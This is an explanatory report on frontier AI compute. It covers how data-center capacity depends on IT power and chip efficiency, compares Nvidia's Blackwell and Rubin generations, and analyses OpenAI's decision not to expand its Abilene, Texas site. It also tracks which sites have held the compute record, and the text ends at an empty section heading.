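# Why AI labs build new data-center sites for newer chips, and what this means for the growth of frontier compute

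## What determines how much compute a data center can supply?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of computers that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Training fits a model to data, and inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers, and compute is the capacity to do this arithmetic. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep increasing the amount they use. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

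The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips designed for it, and Nvidia is their best-known maker. Each new generation of accelerator does more work for the same electricity. A large site takes around two years to build, so a lab that wants more compute has to decide which generation to build for and whether to expand an existing site or start a new one. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle dropped a planned expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas. Judging such decisions requires several quantities that are easy to confuse.

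### From the chip to the fleet

A current Nvidia accelerator is a package containing two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with fast memory beside them. "Chip" here means the whole package. Chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, and Epoch AI puts its power draw at over 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data center. Very fast links join the 72 chips into a group called a scale-up domain, which software can treat almost as one large chip.

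A slower network connects many racks into a cluster, which can work on a single job. A site may hold one cluster or several. A lab's fleet is all the computing hardware it owns or rents, across all sites. A training run is one job that occupies part of that fleet for weeks or months.

The largest site therefore need not hold the largest training cluster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026, but notes that a whole data center does not necessarily work on one training run. An operator can divide a site among customers, and a lab needs many of its chips for inference and small experiments. Buildings also open in stages, months apart, and chips in two buildings can form one cluster only if a fast enough network connects them. A ranking by power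 capacity shows how much computing hardware each site can power, but little about the largest model being trained there.

### Two formulas

The capacity of a site is a rate, in operations per second:

site compute = IT power × performance per watt

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and losses. The land, grid connection and cooling plant determine it, and changing it can take years. Performance per watt is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) the hardware delivers for each watt, and it depends on which chips are installed.

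A data center's IT power is less than the total power the site draws. Unless it has better evidence for a particular site, Epoch AI assumes that total facility power at the peak is 1.2 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for other operators. A "one-gigawatt data center" can therefore have 1,000 MW of computing hardware if the figure refers to IT power, or as little as about 700 MW if it refers to total power.

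A training run uses up a quantity of operations:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × time

Peak FLOP/s is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. No training run sustains it, because chips have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and when a part fails the run has to restart from its last saved state. Utilization is the fraction of peak FLOP/s that goes into useful training arithmetic.

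Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gives a sense of the sizes. Epoch AI puts its training at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on hardware equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If utilization was 40%, which is an assumption for the sake of illustration, the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 million seconds,

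or about 73 days. On 16-bit numbers the H100 is half as fast, and the same run at the same utilization would take 146 days. Nothing about the hardware has changed between the two answers.

### Number formats and quoted gains

Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths. BF16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four (Nvidia's version of FP4 is called NVFP4). Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. They are also less precise, and if precision is too low, rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs now use FP8, as far as the institute knows, while inference can often use just four bits.

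Halving the number of bits in a chip's number format used to double its speed. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a page from the cloud provider DataCrunch, lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. The GB200 follows the same pattern, with 2,500 trillion in BF16, 5,000 trillion in FP8 and 10,000 trillion in FP4. For Rubin, the next generation, Nvidia specifies 4,000 trillion per chip in BF16, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and 35,000 trillion in FP4, so going from 16 bits to eight now multiplies the speed by more than four. Nvidia has evidently put most of the improvement into the shorter formats, and a lab that still trained in BF16 would see rather little of it.

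Data sheets for recent Nvidia chips often quote a higher rate that relies on sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications when a fixed share of the numbers in each small group are zero. Ordinary training does not use this feature, so the relevant figure is the lower "dense" rate.

Comparisons between chips can mislead when one figure is sparse and the other is dense. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin in inference, five times the GB200's rate, and 35 PFLOP/s in training, 3.5 times the GB200's rate. Nvidia now labels the 50 PFLOP/s figure as sparse, and its own sheet lists the GB200's FP4 rate as 20 PFLOP/s sparse and 10 dense. The fivefold gain therefore compares a sparse figure with a dense one, and the gain between the two sparse figures is 2.5 times. Mixing the two kinds of figure can also understate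 the gain. Dividing the FP8 figures for a whole rack, 1,260 PFLOP/s for Rubin and 720 for the GB200, gives a gain of only 1.75 times, because the GB200 figure is sparse and the Rubin figure is dense. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gives a dense FP8 rate for the GB200 that is half of Nvidia's number, which makes the gain per chip 3.5 times.

### Nvidia's generations

The table uses dense FP8 throughout. New chips tend to be running in large numbers about a year after they first ship, and the deployment dates from Rubin onward are projections based on that pattern.

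| Generation | First shipments | Large-scale deployment | Dense FP8 per chip | Rack power | Scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | late 2022 | 2023 | 2 PFLOP/s | no standard rack; 0.7 kW per chip | 8 chips |
| Blackwell (GB200) | late 2024 | 2025 | 5 PFLOP/s | 120–150 kW | 72 chips |
| Rubin | August–October 2026 | 2027 | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 227–240 kW | 72 chips |
| Rubin Ultra | planned for late 2027; its Kyber rack reportedly 2028 | 2028 or 2029 | about 35 PFLOP/s as announced; reportedly halved since | 600 kW (Kyber, as announced) | 144 chips in Kyber; 72 in the current rack |
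| Feynman | planned for 2028 | 2029 or later | not published | not published | up to 1,152 chips, across several racks |

Blackwell also has a later version, the GB300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists it at 15 PFLOP/s in dense FP4, 50% more than the GB200, with no change in FP8 or BF16.

Rubin is only now arriving in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* covers the first quarter of production shipments, the three months to 25 October 2026. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that quarter, a little under a fifth, so most of the hardware Nvidia shipped still belonged to other product lines. Nvidia claims that its largest customers got Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. If that holds at scale, the one-year rule may be slightly pessimistic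 for Rubin.

The rows below Rubin are much less certain. Rubin Ultra was to come in a new rack called Kyber, which doubles the scale-up domain from 72 chips to 144. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would be delayed by more than a year, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the problem to the single large circuit board that replaces the cables between chips, which manufacturers have apparently struggled to make. Trade analyses describe the board as 78 layers thick and close to a square meter in area. SemiAnalysis said that a stopgap, two current racks bolted back to back, was also dropped because the biggest customers did not want to run the pair as one unit. Nvidia had meanwhile replaced the four-die Rubin Ultra chip with a two-die version, which halves the compute per chip.

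Nearly all of this rests on one firm's reporting, which Nvidia has neither confirmed nor clearly denied. The company replied, "Our roadmap is intact," which could refer to the old roadmap or a revised one. Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, had promised plenty of ordinary Rubin systems without addressing Kyber. In November, Nvidia again called its roadmap "on track". The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die chip, so even the basic design is hard to establish from outside the company.

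A delay to Kyber would probably affect a site's capacity less than one might expect, because the scale-up domain mainly affects how fast and how cheaply a site can serve very large models and does not appear in the formula for site compute. The figures first announced for the rack, 5,000 PFLOP/s in FP8 at 600 kW, would make Kyber about one and a half times as efficient as Rubin, but this comparison is unreliable because those figures predate the reported change to the chip and Rubin's power rating has also risen since then.

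Nvidia's product names don't reliably show how many chips are in a domain. The number after "NVL" usually counts the chips, but Sun points out in a comparison of the generations that Nvidia for a time counted dies instead. The "Rubin Ultra NVL576" of 2025 was one Kyber rack with 144 chips of four dies each, while the NVL576 on the roadmap that SemiAnalysis (2026) described in March is a system of several racks.

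Some of Nvidia's customers design competing chips. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and was linking TPUs at rack scale before the GB200 existed, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Amazon designs Trainium, whose third generation also comes in a rack-scale system.

### One gigawatt of Blackwell, and one of Rubin

If a GB200 rack draws 140 kW and a Rubin rack draws 225 kW, a site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of IT power can run about 7,140 GB200 racks with 514,000 chips, or about 4,440 Rubin racks with 320,000 chips. The site can run fewer Rubin chips because each needs more power, but each performs many more operations per second. In the table, one ZFLOP/s is 10²¹ operations per second.

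| Dense format | GB200 chip | Rubin chip | 1 GW of GB200 | 1 GW of Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 4 PFLOP/s | 1.29 ZFLOP/s | 1.28 ZFLOP/s | none |
| FP8 | 5 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 2.57 ZFLOP/s | 5.60 ZFLOP/s | 2.2 times |
| FP4 | 10 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s | 5.14 ZFLOP/s | 11.2 ZFLOP/s | 2.2 times |

In the FP8 row, the Blackwell site has the same peak as 1.3 million H100 chips, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the Rubin site has 2.8 million. In BF16, the Rubin site has no gain over the Blackwell site, because the Rubin chip is 1.6 times as fast but its rack draws 1.6 times as much power.

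The speeds come from Nvidia or agree with its figures, but the rack powers are less certain. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allots 1.2 MW to a block of GB200 racks, and the *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture* (2026) puts eight racks in a block, which makes 150 kW per rack. Sun cites about 120 kW. For Rubin, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes its cooling for 227 kW per rack, while GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows up to 240 kW. The gain is a factor of 1.75 with the least favorable pairing of these numbers and 2.3 with the most favorable, so "about double" is fair for FP8.

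Estimates of how many Rubin chips fit into a gigawatt vary. The figure of 320,000 assumes that racks use all of the IT power. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for other IT equipment, which would lower both columns by about an eighth and leave the ratio unchanged. Supermicro plans for 1,152 chips in every 5 MW, or 230,000 per gigawatt, presumably because its power budget has to cover cooling and other loads as well as the racks. Nvidia advertises 40,000 chips in 100 MW, or 400,000 per gigawatt. That figure depends on MaxLPS, a set of power-management tools that Nvidia projects can fit up to 40% more Rubin chips into the same power budget. It allows 2.5 kW per chip, but a chip's share of a 227 kW rack is over 3 kW, so the chips could not all run at full power at once. Multiplying all 400,000 by their peak speed, as Nvidia's specifications in effect do, therefore overstates the compute the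 site could deliver at any one moment.

A data center's useful output also depends on more than its chips' peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many chips as the GB200, which would mean about 2.5 times as much training per watt. That projection is for a favorable kind of model (a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its parts for each word), though it is close to the ratio of peak speeds. Claims about inference vary far more widely. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, per megawatt. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports a SemiAnalysis benchmark in which Rubin's modeled revenue per gigawatt is 39% higher than that of the best GB300 configuration. The two figures have different baselines, and the second measures income rather than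 work done, but a buyer who already has well-tuned GB300 racks should still expect a good deal less than a tenfold gain.

### How outsiders estimate a site's capacity

Companies rarely publish how many chips a site holds. Most public figures on individual sites come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements.

The central idea is that nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is large and stands outdoors. Analysts at Epoch AI identify the type of cooling unit in a high-resolution image, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then:

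IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. The images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Based on these, the model's estimate is 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

Air-quality permits for backup diesel generators also help, because they list the generators' number and size. Operators often size the generators to carry the site's full load, though Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. Where the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI multiplies the chip count by the power each chip's server draws and adds the 14%. It trusts this method more but can use it less often. For Abilene, it had six separate indications of facility power per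 building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI states that 80% of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 1,000 MW therefore means the true value has a four-in-five chance of being between about 700 and 1,400 MW, so the ranking of similarly sized sites is uncertain. In Epoch AI's own checks, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but this overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 GW for one building. They corrected the estimate because it was plainly impossible, but an error half that size might have gone unnoticed.

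Epoch AI also estimates that its database held only 46% of the world's working AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The hardest sites to find are smaller ones and those without visible cooling, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. To convert power into compute, Epoch AI also needs to know which chip a site uses. When nobody has disclosed the chip, Epoch AI infers the most likely type from estimates of what each company has bought, assuming three months between sale and use. That was a fairly safe guess for most of 2025. For a site that opens in early 2027, mistaking Rubin for Blackwell, or the reverse, would throw off the FP8 estimate by a factor of about 2.2, a larger error than Epoch AI normally expects in its power estimates.

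## Why did OpenAI decline to expand its Abilene data center?

OpenAI has confirmed that it considered expanding its data center in Abilene, Texas, and chose to put the capacity elsewhere, but it has not said why. The best-known explanation, which comes from unnamed sources, is that electricity for the new buildings was a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling its Rubin chips. This explanation is incomplete, because Microsoft took over the project three weeks after the news broke and can install Rubin chips at the same site.

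### The campus and the proposed expansion

Crusoe, a data-center developer, constructs the buildings in Abilene. Oracle leases them, fills them with Nvidia racks and supplies the computing to OpenAI. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, the building program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank launched in January 2025. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*, the developers originally planned a cryptocurrency mine there. The technology commentator Siegler, in *Microsoft Steals a Stargate*, adds that Oracle intended the site for Elon Musk's xAI before OpenAI took it, but xAI backed out when construction fell behind schedule.

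Crusoe broke ground on two buildings in June 2024 and expanded the plan to eight buildings and 1.2 GW in March 2025. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) lists each building's design capacity as 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". This must mean chips, not racks, because 50,000 NVL72 racks would need about 7 GW. The eight buildings are therefore designed for about 400,000 chips in total.

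OpenAI announced the Abilene expansion only as a possibility. Talks about expanding the campus beyond eight buildings began in mid-2025. That July, Oracle also agreed to develop a further 4.5 GW of capacity for OpenAI at various locations. On 23 September, OpenAI (2025) named three new Oracle sites and a "potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the Abilene campus.

Later reports disagree about the size of the expansion. OpenAI gave the only on-the-record figure, 600 MW, which would have brought the campus to 1.8 GW. Bloomberg's sources described growth from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, an addition of about 800 MW. Rounding could explain much of the difference. The two figures could also measure different things, since 600 MW of IT power would mean 840 MW of total power at the 1.4 ratio Epoch AI assumes for most operators. None of the companies has explained the discrepancy.

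### What the companies denied

Bloomberg broke the news on 6 March 2026 in *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center*, which attributed the failed expansion to drawn-out financing negotiations and OpenAI's changing needs. The full report, which appeared in Singapore's The Business Times as *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*, said that work on the eight buildings was continuing and that the 4.5 GW agreement remained on track.

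Much of that was lost as the story spread, and Oracle responded to a simplified version. On Monday it posted on X that reports about Abilene were "false and incorrect". Oracle also said that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep", that two buildings were fully operational, and that it had finished leasing the 4.5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). In a second post the next day, Oracle called any claim of a delay to the site's "planned capacity" inaccurate.

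None of this contradicts Bloomberg's central claim. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* pointed out that Oracle's rebuttal did not address whether the companies had dropped the expansion lease. Ed Ludlow, a Bloomberg reporter on the story, repeated that they were "not moving ahead" with it. Oracle had a reason to defend itself forcefully, since shareholders were already suing it over its disclosures about the buildout.

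Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, confirmed on X that the company had considered expanding Abilene further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". His post is the only on-record account of the decision from anyone who took part in it. A screenshot of a LinkedIn post, supposedly by an insider, also circulated that week, but it was fake.

The Information, a technology news site, cited one person involved in the talks as saying that OpenAI had declined the extra capacity several weeks earlier. Oracle then planned to go ahead with the expansion for a different AI customer, but gave that up too. If that person is right, OpenAI and Oracle made separate decisions, possibly for different reasons.

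### The competing explanations

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, listed financing as the first reason. Oracle's public accounts make this plausible. Tom's Hardware put the company's debt for its Stargate commitments at more than $100 billion, and the strain has continued. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, in the quarter ending in August 2026 Oracle spent $28.45 billion on capital projects, had negative free cash flow of nearly $5.4 billion and completed a $20 billion stock sale. But none of these figures is specific to the Abilene expansion. Financing also explains Oracle's decision better than OpenAI's, because Oracle apparently still thought it could pay for the buildings after OpenAI had declined.

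The same Bloomberg sources also blamed OpenAI's "often-changing demand forecasting". They did not say what had changed in the forecasts, so this explanation may overlap with the one about power and chips. There is little support for reading the news as a sign that demand for AI computing was weakening, although some investors evidently did, and the shares of Oracle, Nvidia and other suppliers fell that day. OpenAI kept the 4.5 GW agreement, and Reuters' sources said other Stargate campuses would supply the 600 MW. OpenAI quite possibly changed its mind about when it needed the capacity, or which chips it wanted, while needing as much as before.

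A third explanation is a winter storm that disrupted liquid-cooling equipment in Abilene early in 2026 and shut buildings down for days. Tom's Hardware presented the storm as one of the causes of the failed expansion and wrote that it affected "several buildings", but only two were operating at the time, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg's sources had said only that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, and both companies replied that the relationship was strong. An outage of a few days in the first winter would be an odd reason to abandon a project of this size, though it can't have helped the negotiations.

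The chip explanation came from a 9 March newsletter in The Information by Anissa Gardizy, "The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away from an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene". According to Tom's Hardware's summary, the expansion would not have electricity for about a year, and Rubin would be available by then. Siegler's account of the same report adds that the project was meant for Blackwell and that OpenAI preferred a site with only Rubin chips. He also quotes a CNBC headline about Oracle "building yesterday's data centers with tomorrow's debt", which shows how quickly the idea caught on.

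This explanation is less well supported than the number of outlets repeating it suggests. Most of the coverage seems to go back to The Information, and OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* states that the power was at least a year off and that OpenAI would buy Rubin chips for a different data center. It credits Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's report as The Business Times printed it mentions neither the power delay nor Rubin. The Decoder also reports that Oracle offered OpenAI six more buildings, probably a confusion with the six of the original eight that were still unfinished.

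### Microsoft takes over

Without Oracle and OpenAI, Crusoe needed a tenant. According to Bloomberg's sources, Nvidia wanted its own chips in the new buildings rather than those of its rival AMD, so it paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped bring in Meta. Nvidia's worry was plausible, since Meta had agreed the month before to deploy 6 GW of AMD equipment. Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Meta declined to comment. Meta and Crusoe did not go on to make a deal.

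On 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build the project for Microsoft. The site will have two buildings, each with 336 MW of IT power, and a 900 MW power plant. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. Its figure of 2.1 GW for the whole of Abilene counts the plant's 900 MW as the new campus's capacity. Crusoe did not publish the price or terms.

Microsoft's plant is much larger than the 350 MW gas-fired plant next door on the OpenAI campus, which draws mainly on the Texas grid and whose plant Oracle has described as a backup. Even with its own plant, Microsoft has to wait until the middle of 2027. A named company has since given that date on the record. It is about fifteen months after the talks failed, which is consistent with the "at least a year" given by The Information's unnamed sources, and it is the best available evidence for the power part of that story.

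The chips start running some time after a building gets power. Crusoe says the first two OpenAI buildings were energized within a year of the start of construction, so by about June 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first was fully operational in late September 2025 and the second in late December. For the Microsoft campus, Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* uses dates from a regulatory filing to project that the first building will be operational in September 2027 and the second in November.

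### The two halves of the campus today

The original campus is nearly finished. In September 2026 Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI, totaling 618 MW. Oracle had installed 131,000 chips in Abilene in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. Magouyrk also said that OpenAI had used the site to train GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that month. Epoch AI ranks Abilene among the three largest AI data centers it knows of, measured by IT power.

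Epoch AI treats the last two buildings as operational since 1 November, a date it extrapolated. Its analysts thought Building 8 looked in March about as Building 3 had the previous September, and assumed it would also need seven more months to become operational. Oracle gave no completion date in September. In March, Tom's Hardware had reported that all eight buildings would be complete by the middle of 2026, while Crusoe was promising completion by the end of the year.

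Less is known about Microsoft's half. Converge Digest's *Crusoe nears 5 GW of contracted AI infrastructure capacity* reported that Crusoe had recently broken ground there. The latest high-resolution satellite image on Epoch AI's page dates from January 2026, two months before Microsoft's involvement became public, so the 2027 dates are based on the builder's statements to regulators and the press.

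| | Eight buildings for OpenAI | Two buildings for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | 672 MW |
| Chips that Epoch AI assumes | Blackwell (B200 and B300) | Rubin |
| Estimated compute, in H100-equivalents | 1.02 million | 1.48 million |
| H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | about 1,240 | about 2,200 |
| Estimated capital cost | $31.2 billion | $25.5 billion |
| All buildings operational | November 2026 (estimate) | November 2027 (projection) |

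On these estimates, Microsoft's two new buildings will have 45% more compute than the eight old ones with 18% less power. That is about 1.8 times as much compute per megawatt, near the bottom of the 1.75 to 2.3 range implied by published rack powers. If the new buildings held Blackwell chips with the same compute per megawatt as the original campus, they would have about 830,000 H100-equivalents. The newer chips therefore add about 650,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had in all of Abilene in the summer of 2026.

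The power figures are fairly solid. Crusoe has stated the IT power of the new buildings, and Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six of the old ones matches Epoch AI's figure of 103 MW each. Epoch AI inferred the choice of Rubin from which chips will be available in 2027. Crusoe has said only that the new buildings can support the rack densities of "the next generation of GPU architectures". If Microsoft installed Blackwell instead, the new half of the site would have less compute than the old half.

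The costs in the table can't show that Rubin is the better buy. They come to about $31,000 per H100-equivalent for the old buildings and $17,000 for the new, but both estimates also work out to almost exactly $38 million per megawatt. Epoch AI has apparently applied the same cost per unit of power to both chip generations. If so, the saving per unit of compute only restates the assumption that Rubin is more efficient.

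### Do newer chips explain the decision?

A gain of 1.8 times is a strong reason not to put Blackwell in a building that opens in autumn 2027, by which time Rubin should be in large-scale use. Tom's Hardware argued on these grounds that 600 MW of Blackwell at a site without power would have made no commercial sense for OpenAI. This seems to me a sound argument against buying Blackwell for the expansion.

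It is a much weaker argument against the site, because there were no buildings to be out of date when the talks failed. Crusoe had started clearing the land in November 2025 and was still clearing it in mid-January. Nvidia reportedly paid its deposit to keep AMD's chips out, which it would have had little reason to do if the project could take only Blackwell. Microsoft then took the same land from the same developer, with a design for newer hardware. OpenAI could presumably have asked for the same thing, so it must have had a further reason not to.

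Siegler suggests that OpenAI did not want to mix chip generations. But Crusoe designed each Abilene building to run its 50,000 chips on a single network, so OpenAI could have put two Rubin buildings beside eight Blackwell ones without mixing generations within a building. Siegler's explanation would be stronger if OpenAI wanted to use all ten buildings for one training run, but nobody has reported that it did.

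Siegler makes a more promising point about financing. Lenders often want to know which chips a data center will hold, because the chips serve as collateral for the debt. If Oracle had arranged its financing around Blackwell, a switch to Rubin would have meant reopening negotiations that were already dragging on, so the financing and chip problems would have been connected. This is conjecture, though, because no one who knows the contract has described its terms.

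The delay alone may also have been enough reason for OpenAI to decline. OpenAI was developing other sites with Oracle, and Epoch AI projects that one of them, in Shackelford County, Texas, will have its first capacity in January 2027, more than eight months before Microsoft's first building in Abilene. A lab that can run Rubin chips at one site in January has little reason to sign for another that opens in September, particularly if the later site comes with older chips. Microsoft could more easily accept the later date because, as Siegler notes, it has a large cloud business besides frontier training and can find a use for almost any building with power.

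## Are labs really moving from larger clusters to new sites?

OpenAI's decision about Abilene is a single case. Whether labs in general now prefer new sites depends on whether one counts running or planned capacity. About two thirds of the capacity growth that Epoch AI recorded in the first half of 2026 came from sites that already had chips, but most of the growth it projected for the following two years was at sites that had none.

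The number of new sites also depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The resulting boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, counts as one site, although Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes it as a mix of weatherproof tents, rented halls and ordinary buildings. Google's campuses in New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster, all in the same part of Ohio, count as three. Together, Google's three campuses had about 520,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, slightly more than OpenAI's Abilene site. Epoch AI also counts Microsoft's two buildings next to OpenAI's in Abilene as a separate site.

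### The record-holders since August 2024

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of the sites that had held the record for computing capacity in a single data center. The first nine rows of the table come from that list, and the last two come from later estimates for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Date | Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | How it took the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
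| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 | first on the list |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | new to the list |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 | expansion |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | new to the list |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | new to the list |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | expansion |
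| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | new to the list |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | expansion |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | expansion (doubtful) |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | new to the list |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | expansion |

On the June list, five records went to sites new to the list and four to expansions. In early October, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 536,000 H100-equivalents, so it can hardly have had 760,000 in May, and that record should probably be removed. With that change and the two records that later estimates add for Colossus 2, the count is six for new sites and four for expansions.

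That narrow lead overstates the role of new sites, because some of them took the record only after expanding. Prometheus already had about 410,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, a month before it took the record, and Colossus 2 had been running for eight months when it passed a million. Only New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta took the record with the first chips they switched on, though Colossus 1 nearly did, growing from 25,000 to 100,000 in three weeks.

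The record has changed sites mostly because companies have overtaken one another. It passed from New Carlisle to Atlanta when Microsoft overtook Amazon. Amazon had not abandoned New Carlisle, and it retook the record there ten weeks later. Only Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has held the record at two different sites.

### Where the new capacity went

The record covers only one site at a time, but the June list also gives dated construction steps for every site Epoch AI was tracking. Together, these steps added about 3.9 million H100-equivalents of capacity between the end of 2025 and 11 June, when the list was published. About 2.6 million of that was at 15 sites that already had chips, and the rest was at ten sites that had none on record. Cutting Prometheus to its October figure lowers the existing sites' share from 65% to 63%.

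The projections on the same list, by contrast, suggest a move to new sites. They add roughly 22 million H100-equivalents by April 2028, about 70% of them at sites that had no working chips in June 2026. Four very large projects make up half of the total: Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana; the developer QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa; Google's Goodnight in Texas; and OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI expected Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to be the next three sites to take the record after Colossus 2, starting in October 2027.

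I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 70%. The last sites to open have the newest chips, which provide more compute per megawatt, so the shift would be smaller if measured in power. Companies also tend to announce a new campus at its full size years ahead, while an expansion may not be visible until construction starts. In June, for example, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would stop at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but by August it expected 1.8 million.

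New projects can also fall behind schedule. In June, the QTS campus was due to have almost a million H100-equivalents by mid-November. At the end of November, it was not among the five largest sites, even though the fifth-largest had only 769,000, so either the opening is late or Epoch AI has lowered its estimate.

### The largest sites, now and as planned

The ranking by power changed during November 2026. On 6 November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. By the end of the month, it had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW.

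| Rank | IT power at the end of November 2026 | Planned final IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colossus 2: 1,246 MW | Fairwater Wisconsin: 2,263 MW (2028) |
| 2 | New Carlisle: 1,037 MW | New Carlisle: 1,925 MW (2028) |
| 3 | Abilene: 824 MW | Stargate New Mexico: 1,750 MW (2028) |
| 4 | Prometheus: 676 MW | Hyperion: 1,632 MW (2028) |
| 5 | Fairwater Atlanta: 636 MW | Colossus 2: 1,531 MW (2027) |

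Three of the five largest planned sites (Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle and Colossus 2) already have chips running, so their owners will reach the planned sizes by expanding them. Abilene falls out of the top five because OpenAI's campus there is complete at 824 MW. If OpenAI had taken the extra 600 MW, Abilene would have come close to Colossus 2's planned size.

These rankings matter less than the attention they get might suggest, because most of the tracked capacity is at smaller sites. The five largest operating sites together have about 4.4 GW, or 28% of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks.

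### OpenAI

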